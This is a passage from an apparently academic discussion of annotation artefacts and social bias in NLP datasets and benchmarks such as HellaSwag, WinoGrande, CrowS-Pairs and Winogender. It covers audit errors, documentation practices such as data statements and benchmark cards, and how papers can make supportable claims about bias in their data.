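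Chizhov and colleagues also tested models with and without the beginning of each passage. On average, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same without it. For 18% of the questions, all ten models in one comparison chose the right ending without the beginning. They conclude that the beginning plays no decisive role in about 68% of cases. This is too strong, because a model may use the beginning when it is available and reach the same answer in another way when it is not. Srikanth and Rudinger similarly found that a model could use SNLI's premises despite the artefacts. Qwen 2.5 32B, a large model, got about 84% right with the beginning and 62% without it, so it clearly made some use of it. But guessing gives only 25%, so the 62% score shows that a model can still identify many of the right answers from the filtered endings alone.

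Chizhov and colleagues accept that HellaSwag scores, together with those on other benchmarks, may still help to rank models, but they object to treating HellaSwag scores as a measure of common sense.

Human review also has limits. Human reviewers had checked the programming tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI's "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Many of the automatic tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems in training.

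### WinoGrande

WinoGrande used both human checks and a filter. The dataset is a larger version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 puzzles about pronouns. A typical pair of puzzles is "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large" and the same sentence with "small" instead of "large". "It" is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second, so a system that always associates "it" with the trophy will get one of them wrong.

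Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, collected 77,000 questions of this kind from crowdworkers. Three other workers checked each one, and about 53,000 passed. The researchers then applied a filter called AFLite:

1. They trained the language model RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, which they then discarded, and used it to turn each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers.
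2. They trained 64 simple classifiers on these lists, each on a different random selection of 10,000 questions. Each classifier predicted the answers to the questions outside its selection.
3. They scored each question by the share of these predictions that were right, and removed the 500 with the highest scores, provided that each score was at least 75%.
4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 until fewer than 500 questions in a round reached 75%.

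The filter left 12,282 questions, about a quarter of those that entered it. One pair it flagged was about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks. One sentence says this was because he found "them" exciting, and the other says it was because he found "them" dull. A system can work out what "them" refers to in both sentences by matching the positive word with the thing the monkey loved. Word counts would not easily reveal this pattern, because it depends on how the parts of the sentence relate to each other.

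Sakaguchi and colleagues measured the distance between questions with different answers in RoBERTa's representation. The distance fell from 2.53 to 0.12 with AFLite, but only to 2.42 with a filter based on pointwise mutual information, the measure that had revealed SNLI's telltale words. However, AFLite had used the same representation to filter the questions, so the result does not show whether a different model could find other clues.

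Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, tested for such clues by deleting the two candidates from each sentence. The trophy example becomes "doesn't fit into because it is too large", which nobody could solve. They gave credit only if a model got both twins right, so guessing would score 25%. A RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande scored 31.05% on WinoGrande and 40.35% on the original Winograd puzzles. They concluded that WinoGrande had far fewer artefacts than the original puzzles, but still had some.

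The evidence for the remaining artefacts is fairly weak. The test used 284 pairs from WinoGrande, and guessing would score 31% or more about 1% of the time. Another test, on only the part of each sentence containing the pronoun, gave 22.34%, slightly below chance. When Elazar and colleagues trained the model by a different method, its score without the candidates was 17.69%, also below chance.

In removing one kind of bias, the filter had a more serious side effect. It often removed one twin and kept the other, which weakened the protection that the twins provided. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that slightly more than half of the questions left after filtering have no twin, and that many do not meet the criteria for a Winograd schema. Elazar and colleagues' model got 78.3% of all the development questions right but only 71.5% of those that still had a twin,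 which implies that it got about 84% of the others right. The questions without a twin may have been easier because they contained artefacts, as Elazar and colleagues suspect.

Developers still often use WinoGrande to evaluate new language models, according to *WinoWhat* (2025). WinoGrande also passed the test that HellaSwag failed. When Chizhov and colleagues removed the question text, the model they tested scored 49.8% on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%. But this result is very little evidence that the sentences are free of artefacts, because WinoGrande's answer options are single words, such as names, which gave the model almost nothing to guess from.

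### Benchmarks for social bias

Researchers often check a model for demographic bias by testing it on a benchmark made for the purpose. They can check a dataset in the same way if they first train the model on it. The WinoGrande paper did this by training a model on WinoGrande and testing it on the Winogender schemas. A good result is reassuring only if the benchmark measures bias reliably.

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are well-known benchmarks for stereotypes. Each item in CrowS-Pairs is a pair of similar sentences, one more stereotypical than the other. The score is the share of pairs in which a model assigns the higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence, so an unbiased model should score about 50%. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined these two benchmarks along with WinoBias and Winogender. They found that the benchmarks often lacked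 a clear statement of what they measured. Some pairs of sentences also differed in more than the group they mentioned, so a model could assign one a higher probability for reasons unrelated to the stereotype.

A benchmark can be unreliable even if its items look sensible. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (Selvam, Dev and colleagues, 2023) tested two benchmarks by making small changes that should not have affected the measured bias. In a sentence from one of them, Winogender, an electrician warns a homeowner that he might need an extra day to finish the work. The model SpanBERT changed its answer when the pronoun became "she", which counts as gender bias. When the researchers replaced "warned" with "cautioned", the model gave the same answer for both pronouns.

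Such changes also affected which model looked less biased. SpanBERT scored better than a small version of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, on the original Winogender sentences, but worse when Selvam and colleagues added a clause about the second person in the sentence, such as "who just returned from the beach".

The other benchmark, BiasNLI, has about two million pairs like "The doctor bought a bagel" and "The man bought a bagel". The right label is neutral, since the doctor may be a woman. Changing "bought" to "did not buy" in both sentences does not change the right label, but it cut the measured bias of one older model from 41.64 to 13.40. That model and RoBERTa also swapped places in the ranking. Even using a random tenth of the occupations, with the sentences unchanged, often changed the order of three models, including the older one.

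These results show that a score depends partly on arbitrary choices by the people who wrote the sentences, not that the models were free of gender bias. The paper that introduced Winogender had already warned that the dataset could reveal bias but not prove its absence. An author who cites a good Winogender score as evidence of no bias is therefore using the dataset in a way that the paper ruled out.

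### Errors in the audit itself

A sound test can still give a wrong result if there is a mistake in the code that runs it. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, describe the mistakes they found in their own work. They were checking five safety benchmarks by changing the items slightly and measuring how the models' scores responded. Several of their mistakes produced numbers that looked entirely plausible:

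- **Reversed scale:** A model scored 0.99 on CrowS-Pairs, which looked like excellent fairness. The code had marked the stereotypical sentence in each pair as the correct answer, so the model had actually preferred the stereotype almost every time.
- **Changes that never arrived:** One change was supposed to alter how the answer options were labelled. On TruthfulQA and BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, the new scoring code ignored it completely, so the models were answering exactly the same questions as before. A reader would have concluded that their answers were very stable.
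- **Right answers in first place:** On a version of TruthfulQA, the right answers always came first in the list. One model got a perfect score, which a mild preference for early options could explain.
- **Unreadable answers:** A program that extracted the models' answers from their text could read only 44% of one model's answers to TruthfulQA. It counted the other 56% as wrong.

Li and colleagues introduced another error while fixing an earlier one. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic and harmless statements, the repaired code looked for two particular words among the model's 50 most probable next words. Usually neither word was among them, so the code gave the same default answer each time and the measured effect of rewording was exactly zero. They discovered the error only when they inspected the underlying probabilities.

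They also describe a result on BBQ that is ambiguous even when the code works. A fair model should not change its answer when a question mentions a different group. One model's answers did not change at all, but it got only 34% of the questions right, about the same as the 33% expected from guessing among the three options. The unchanged answers could come from a fair model or from one that was not really doing the task.

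This case study of one team's code covers two models with about seven billion parameters each and only 200 items from each benchmark. Li and colleagues do not claim that their list of errors is complete or that other audits have the same ones. None of their ten model-benchmark combinations passed all six reliability checks, but none could have, because they had not fully implemented the checks. The study shows that such errors happen and can go unnoticed, but not how often.

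### What a clean audit establishes

An audit that finds no problems is informative if a reader can tell what it would have detected. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) proposes ten tests for datasets, modelled on the small tests that programmers write for software. Each one checks something specific, such as whether a certain feature of the text helps to predict the label. The test measures how much information about the label, in bits, a particular language model can extract from that feature. The dataset passes or fails depending on whether this amount is above or below a stated tolerance.

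The words that an SNLI premise and hypothesis share should not be enough to predict the label. Zhang and colleagues found that these words provided 0.289 bits of information about the label, while the two full sentences provided 0.969. SNLI therefore failed their test, which had a tolerance of 0.01 bits.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the rest of the text in the Davidson tweets added useful information beyond the offensive words. The full tweets provided 0.649 bits about whether a tweet was hateful, offensive or neither, and the offensive words alone provided 0.563. The dataset passed with a tolerance of 0.01 bits but would have failed with 0.1, which they also consider reasonable, so a report that it passed is incomplete without the tolerance.

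A good audit that finds no bias therefore shows only that a bias of a stated kind, if it exists, is probably smaller than a stated size in the data examined. Even this can be valuable, because if auditors who know what to look for read 300 randomly chosen items about a group and find no insults, insults to that group are rare in the dataset.

Auditors can find out how sensitive their test is by planting a bias and checking whether the test finds it. Feng and colleagues built artificial datasets with planted biases, which the hypothesis-only baseline failed to find. Li and colleagues mention a similar method for audit code, inserting errors deliberately. They point out that it works only for errors that somebody has thought of, and the same is true of planted biases.

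Several clean audits are stronger evidence than one, especially if they use different tests. Suppose that a dataset may have three independent biases, each with a probability of 50%: an annotation artefact, labels that are unfair to speakers of a dialect, and a skew towards American topics. Suppose also that one audit has an 80% chance of detecting the artefact if it exists, that another has the same chance of detecting the unfair labels, and that neither can detect any other bias or ever gives a false alarm. If both find nothing, Bayes' theorem gives these probabilities:

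| Bias | Before the audits | After both audits find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation artefact | 50% | 17% |
| Labels unfair to a dialect | 50% | 17% |
| Skew towards American topics | 50% | 50% |

The probability that the dataset has none of the three biases rises from 12.5% to about 35%. If both audits had looked for artefacts instead, each with an independent 80% chance of detecting them, the probability would have risen only to 24%. If both had used the same test, which would miss the same artefacts each time, the second audit might have added nothing.

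Repeating the same test still helps catch mistakes in how someone carried it out. Go and Falenska found the error in the study of men's and women's newspaper articles by rerunning its experiments. A second team writing its own code for CrowS-Pairs would probably have noticed that a score of 0.99 meant the opposite of what it seemed to mean.

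## What a paper can justifiably say about bias in its data

Authors who reuse a dataset can rarely show that it is free of bias, but they can nearly always say something true and useful about it. How much they can say depends on whether they only downloaded the data, read someone else's audit, or tested it themselves.

### The parts of a supportable claim

Readers can check a claim about bias if the paper states the kind of bias, the group or pattern concerned, the test, the sample, the result, and the use that the claim covers. "We found no demographic bias" gives only the kind and the result. That claim could be based on a count of the women in the dataset, a comparison of error rates for two dialects, or a reading of twenty items, and each would justify a different conclusion.

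ACL Rolling Review already asks authors who analyse bias in a model to state which definition of bias they use and why. Its guidance doesn't extend this to datasets, but the reason for it applies equally well to them.

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the ten dataset tests, give a good example of how to write the middle of the claim. They state which feature they tested, which language model they used and how much information they would tolerate, so a reader who prefers a stricter limit can apply it to the same result.

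### One sentence rewritten three ways

The sentence to replace is "We use popular public datasets, so our work is free of bias." Authors who ran no check could write this instead:

> We use this dataset because earlier papers report results on it, which lets us compare methods. We did not check it for bias or search for published audits. Our results show how the methods score on this dataset, not how well they would work for any particular group of people.

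This version keeps comparability, the best reason for choosing a popular dataset, but no longer infers that the dataset is sound because it is popular. It is honest but weak, and reviewers may reasonably ask why the authors didn't spend an hour searching.

Authors who rely on a published audit should report what it found. For the Davidson tweets, they could write:

> Sap and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on this dataset. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, it marked 46% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of white-aligned ones. We did not repeat this test on our own classifier. It may make similar errors, so we advise against using it to remove posts.

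If the audit found nothing, the authors should say what it looked for and the smallest bias it would probably have detected. They should also confirm that the audit covered the version and the part of the dataset they use, because an audit of the test items gives little evidence about the training items.

Authors who ran their own check can say more. The figures here are invented:

> To look for annotation artefacts, we trained RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 41% of the 5,000 test items correctly, compared with 34% for the majority baseline, so the hypotheses alone partly predict the labels. On the 2,950 items it got wrong, our method scored 71% and the earlier method 66%. Our method's advantage therefore does not come only from clues that this model could find. We did not test for demographic bias.

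The last sentence is there because readers may otherwise take a test for one kind of bias as a test for all of them.

### What documentation adds

Authors need to know where their data came from to name the groups and uses that a claim covers. Rogers, Baldwin and Leins (2021) pointed out in *'Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?'* that a perfectly representative dataset may be impossible to make, but that dataset makers can still document what is missing from their data.

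Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, proposed that the makers of a dataset publish a data statement describing why they chose the texts, which variety of the language the texts are in, who wrote and annotated them, and in what situation people produced them. Papers that only use the dataset would include a summary of 60 to 100 words and cite the full statement. Bender and Friedman expected this to seem redundant for well-known datasets, but argued that "it is critical to consider the data anew each time", so that authors make sure the data suit the work at hand. They ask authors to examine the data in relation to their goals and report the limitations, but don't require an ideal fit.

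"Data Statements for Natural Language Processing" includes a sample statement for about 19,000 tweets from Waseem and Hovy's dataset and Waseem's later one. About 23% of the tweets were reactions to an Australian cooking show, and most of the writers were probably white. Of the 16 activists who served as expert annotators, 11 were white Europeans, none described themselves as black, and only one had English as a native language.

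The statement gives readers good reason to wonder how the annotators dealt with African American English, but it can't answer the question because it doesn't describe their mistakes. Davidson and colleagues had to train a classifier on the activists' labels to find that it marked black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones.

Bender and Friedman say that data statements do not solve the whole problem of bias. The original version of the data statement also has no field for annotation artefacts, because Bender and Friedman use "bias" only for systematic and unfair discrimination. A dataset could therefore have a complete data statement and still let a system predict the labels from half of each item.

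McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) expanded the data statement form to 17 parts in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. One part covers limitations, and another covers maintenance, including where users can learn about errors and how they will find out that a dataset is outdated. McMillan-Major and Bender also ask dataset makers to say when they don't know something. Otherwise, later users can't tell whether a missing detail was unknown or forgotten.

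In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, which serve a similar purpose to data statements but cover every kind of data, not just language. McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024), in *Data Statements*, compared the two formats and tried out data statements with 38 practitioners, who brought 29 datasets. They found that having an outsider interview a dataset's makers was a good way to get useful detail. One open question they list is what evidence there is that such documentation reduces bias.

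### Documentation for benchmarks

More recent proposals cover the benchmark as a whole, including how it scores systems. In *BenchmarkCards*, Sokol, Daly and colleagues (2024) designed a standard card for documenting a benchmark's objectives, methods, data sources and limitations. In their user studies, the cards made it easier to choose a benchmark. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) proposes using such cards to state what a benchmark assumes about the people and decisions involved, so that a hospital could check which assumptions hold there.

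Most benchmarks fall well short of this. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, combined public records on 635 benchmarks and found that the records for the median benchmark contained only 10.7% of the information they looked for. Some of the rest may exist in places their software didn't search. They collect the information automatically because people have seldom adopted forms they must fill in by hand. They argue that a partly completed card is still useful.

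*Auto-BenchmarkCard* (2025) goes further and uses language models to draft the cards from papers and online catalogues. McMillan-Major and colleagues prefer manual writing because they think automation distances authors from their data. Automatic drafting seems reasonable for facts such as a dataset's size or licence. It is less useful for bias because, unless it guesses, a program that summarises existing documents will report only biases that somebody has already documented.

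Nayeem and Rafiei found a gap in dataset documentation that matters especially to people who reuse data. They distinguish source users, who produced a benchmark's content, from target users, whose needs its scores are supposed to reflect. They read the documentation of 11 text benchmarks and five collections of captioned images. All 16 documented their sources in a form that others could inspect, such as named examinations or websites. All 16 also mentioned target users or settings, but none did so in a form that others could inspect. Only nine gave any information about the annotators.

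A medical benchmark's documentation may name the professional examination its questions came from. A reader then knows the source, but not whether a high score means a system would help a nurse in a rural clinic. Nayeem and Rafiei propose a short six-field checklist that includes the target users, the annotators and how the scoring rule treats valid alternative answers.

### A routine for reusing a dataset

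Gevers and colleagues observe that proposed fixes for benchmarks often address a few problems and neglect the rest. Checks for bias have the same limitation, so a sensible routine combines several that take little effort.

The first step is to compare the planned use of a dataset with the use its makers intended, which can reveal selection bias. ACL Rolling Review already asks authors in its checklist whether they used existing data in line with its intended use, if the makers specified one. Authors can also compare the people and situations the texts come from with those their claims are about.

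Bender and Friedman give an invented example of what can go wrong. An American hospital shares a system that detects disease outbreaks from tweets, and a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts it. The developers adapt it to collect local tweets, but it performs badly because its language identifier, trained on edited American and British English, discards most of the tweets from Abuja as "not English". A data statement for the language identifier would have let the hospital's staff anticipate the problem.

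The second step is to look for published audits and corrected versions of the dataset, by searching for its name with words such as "bias", "artefacts" and "errors" and by checking the papers that cite it. Authors should repeat the search for any older datasets it borrows from, since the borrowed items can contain errors. A search for TruthfulQA, for example, would find the two-option version that its creators now recommend. Authors should then state which version they used. A search can reveal any kind of bias, but only if somebody has already reported it.

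If authors search for audits of a dataset and find none, they can report that, with the date and the search terms. "We searched for audits of this dataset in November 2026 and found none" is a modest statement that readers can check. It is also more informative than "no bias is known", because readers learn that the dataset may never have been audited.

The third step is a partial-input baseline, which can reveal annotation artefacts, except those that depend on both parts of an item. It usually takes one extra training run with code the authors already have.

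In some tasks, such as sentiment classification, each item is a single text, so there is no part to hide. Authors can instead test whether one suspicious feature predicts the label, as Zhang and colleagues did with the offensive words in the Davidson tweets. They also found that the difference in length between the two responses was a common artefact in preference data for chatbots. Someone who trains a chatbot on such data could therefore check how often the preferred response is the longer one.

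The fourth step is to report results by subgroup, which can reveal unequal performance, and to give the number of items in each. Suppose a test set has 960 tweets in mainstream English and 40 in African American English. A system labels 864 of the first group correctly (90%) and 34 of the second (85%). The Clopper–Pearson method, which ACL Rolling Review mentions as one way to calculate a margin of error, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 92% for the first group and 70% to 94% for the second. The system may work equally well for both groups or much worse for the second. Readers who did not know that the second group had only 40 tweets would probably take the five-point gap at face value or dismiss it as small.

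Accuracy is not enough if the labels are unfair, as the Davidson tweets showed, so a paper should report each kind of error separately. It would also help to have people who know the dialect recheck some of the labels, because no score based on those labels can show that they are wrong.

Many datasets don't record who wrote each text. McMillan-Major and Bender advise against filling such gaps in the documentation by guessing, such as by inferring people's gender from their names. They recommend using surveys of the wider population instead, such as studies of who edits Wikipedia. These surveys can describe the writers as a group, but they can't be used to assign individual texts to subgroups. A paper in this position should report that a comparison by subgroup was not possible.

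### When a bias threatens a comparison of methods

Many papers claim only that one method scores higher than another, and make no claim about society or language understanding. A dataset's bias matters to that comparison mainly if one method benefits from it more than the other.

Suppose that an artefact gives away the label in 60% of a test set's items (the "easy" ones) and that the other 40% are "hard". A system's overall score is then

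0.6 × (accuracy on easy items) + 0.4 × (accuracy on hard items).

The table shows two invented comparisons. In the first, both systems exploit the artefact equally well, and in the second, System A exploits it more.

| Comparison | System | Easy items | Hard items | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal use of the artefact | A | 92% | 60% | 79.2% |
| Equal use of the artefact | B | 92% | 68% | 82.4% |
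| More use by System A | A | 95% | 60% | 81.0% |
| More use by System A | B | 88% | 68% | 80.0% |

In the first comparison, the better system still scores higher, but its eight-point lead on the hard items shrinks to 3.2 points overall. On a small test set, readers could mistake that lead for chance. In the second comparison, System A scores one point higher overall, although it is eight points worse on the items that require the task. Reporting the two groups of items separately would show the eight-point difference in both cases.

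Biased labels can do more damage, because they lower a system's score for correct answers. Suppose a test set of 1,000 tweets contains 50 harmless ones in African American English that annotators wrongly labelled as offensive. System A has learned to imitate the annotators and labels all 50 as offensive. System B correctly labels them as harmless, and gets 30 more of the other 950 right than System A does. System A wins by 20 tweets on the official labels, although System B would win by 80 if the labels were correct.

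The risk is greatest when a new method lets a system use the information that is skewed. The two teams that used information about a tweet's author to detect abuse tested their methods on a dataset in which three accounts had posted most of the racist and sexist tweets. Their improvement may have come largely from recognising those accounts, so the bias undermines the comparison itself as well as its wider relevance.

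In other comparisons, the bias makes no difference. If two programs train the same model and produce the same outputs, but one takes half the time, its speed advantage doesn't depend on whether the labels are fair. A result may also hold for the kind of text in the dataset despite selection bias. A tagger that beats another on newspaper articles is better on those articles, though the other could be better on teenagers' messages.

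### The burden on authors

How thoroughly authors should check for bias depends on what they claim. Authors who only compare methods may feel that checking is somebody else's job, and they are right that they don't need the full routine. A paper on training speed, for example, needs no results by dialect, and the sample statement for authors who ran no check is only three sentences long. Authors need more evidence if they claim that their method understands arguments better, or that a company could use it to moderate posts.

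Bender and Friedman estimate that someone who already has the necessary information can write a full data statement in two to three hours, though gathering the information may take much longer. That work falls mainly on a dataset's makers, who need to do it only once, and later users can cite the result.

The objection is stronger against compulsory forms. Bender and Friedman imagine a future in which the ACL makes a strict data statement a condition of publication. In this future, fewer papers from under-represented regions appear, because conferences reject them over missing or incomplete statements. Researchers also make fewer new datasets, because reusing an old one and copying its statement is easier. The danger is real, because a rule meant to make people examine their data would push them towards datasets that are already popular. Bender and Friedman suggest mentoring for authors and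 wide voluntary use before any standard. A rule that accepts "we did not check" as an answer would also avoid much of the problem.

### Whether candour leads to rejection

Authors may also fear that reviewers will use an admitted bias against them. ACL Rolling Review acknowledges this fear and says it will instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations. A conference checklist reproduced in *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) contains the same promise. Neither document shows that reviewers comply, and an author whose paper is rejected will rarely know whether admitting the bias was the reason.

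The guidance also argues that it would be worse if reviewers discovered a limitation that the authors had left out. This is persuasive for SNLI or the Davidson tweets, since a reviewer can find the audits in minutes. It is less persuasive for a bias that only the authors have noticed, because they could probably leave it out without being caught. The guidance's other argument still applies to those cases: individual acts of openness help to establish honest norms, though this appeals more to the authors' conscience than to their self-interest.

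In the checklist reproduced in *Benchmark Health Index*, "No" means that a paper has limitations but doesn't discuss them, and "N/A" means that it has none. An author who picks "N/A" because the dataset is popular is therefore making a much stronger claim than one who admits to not having checked.
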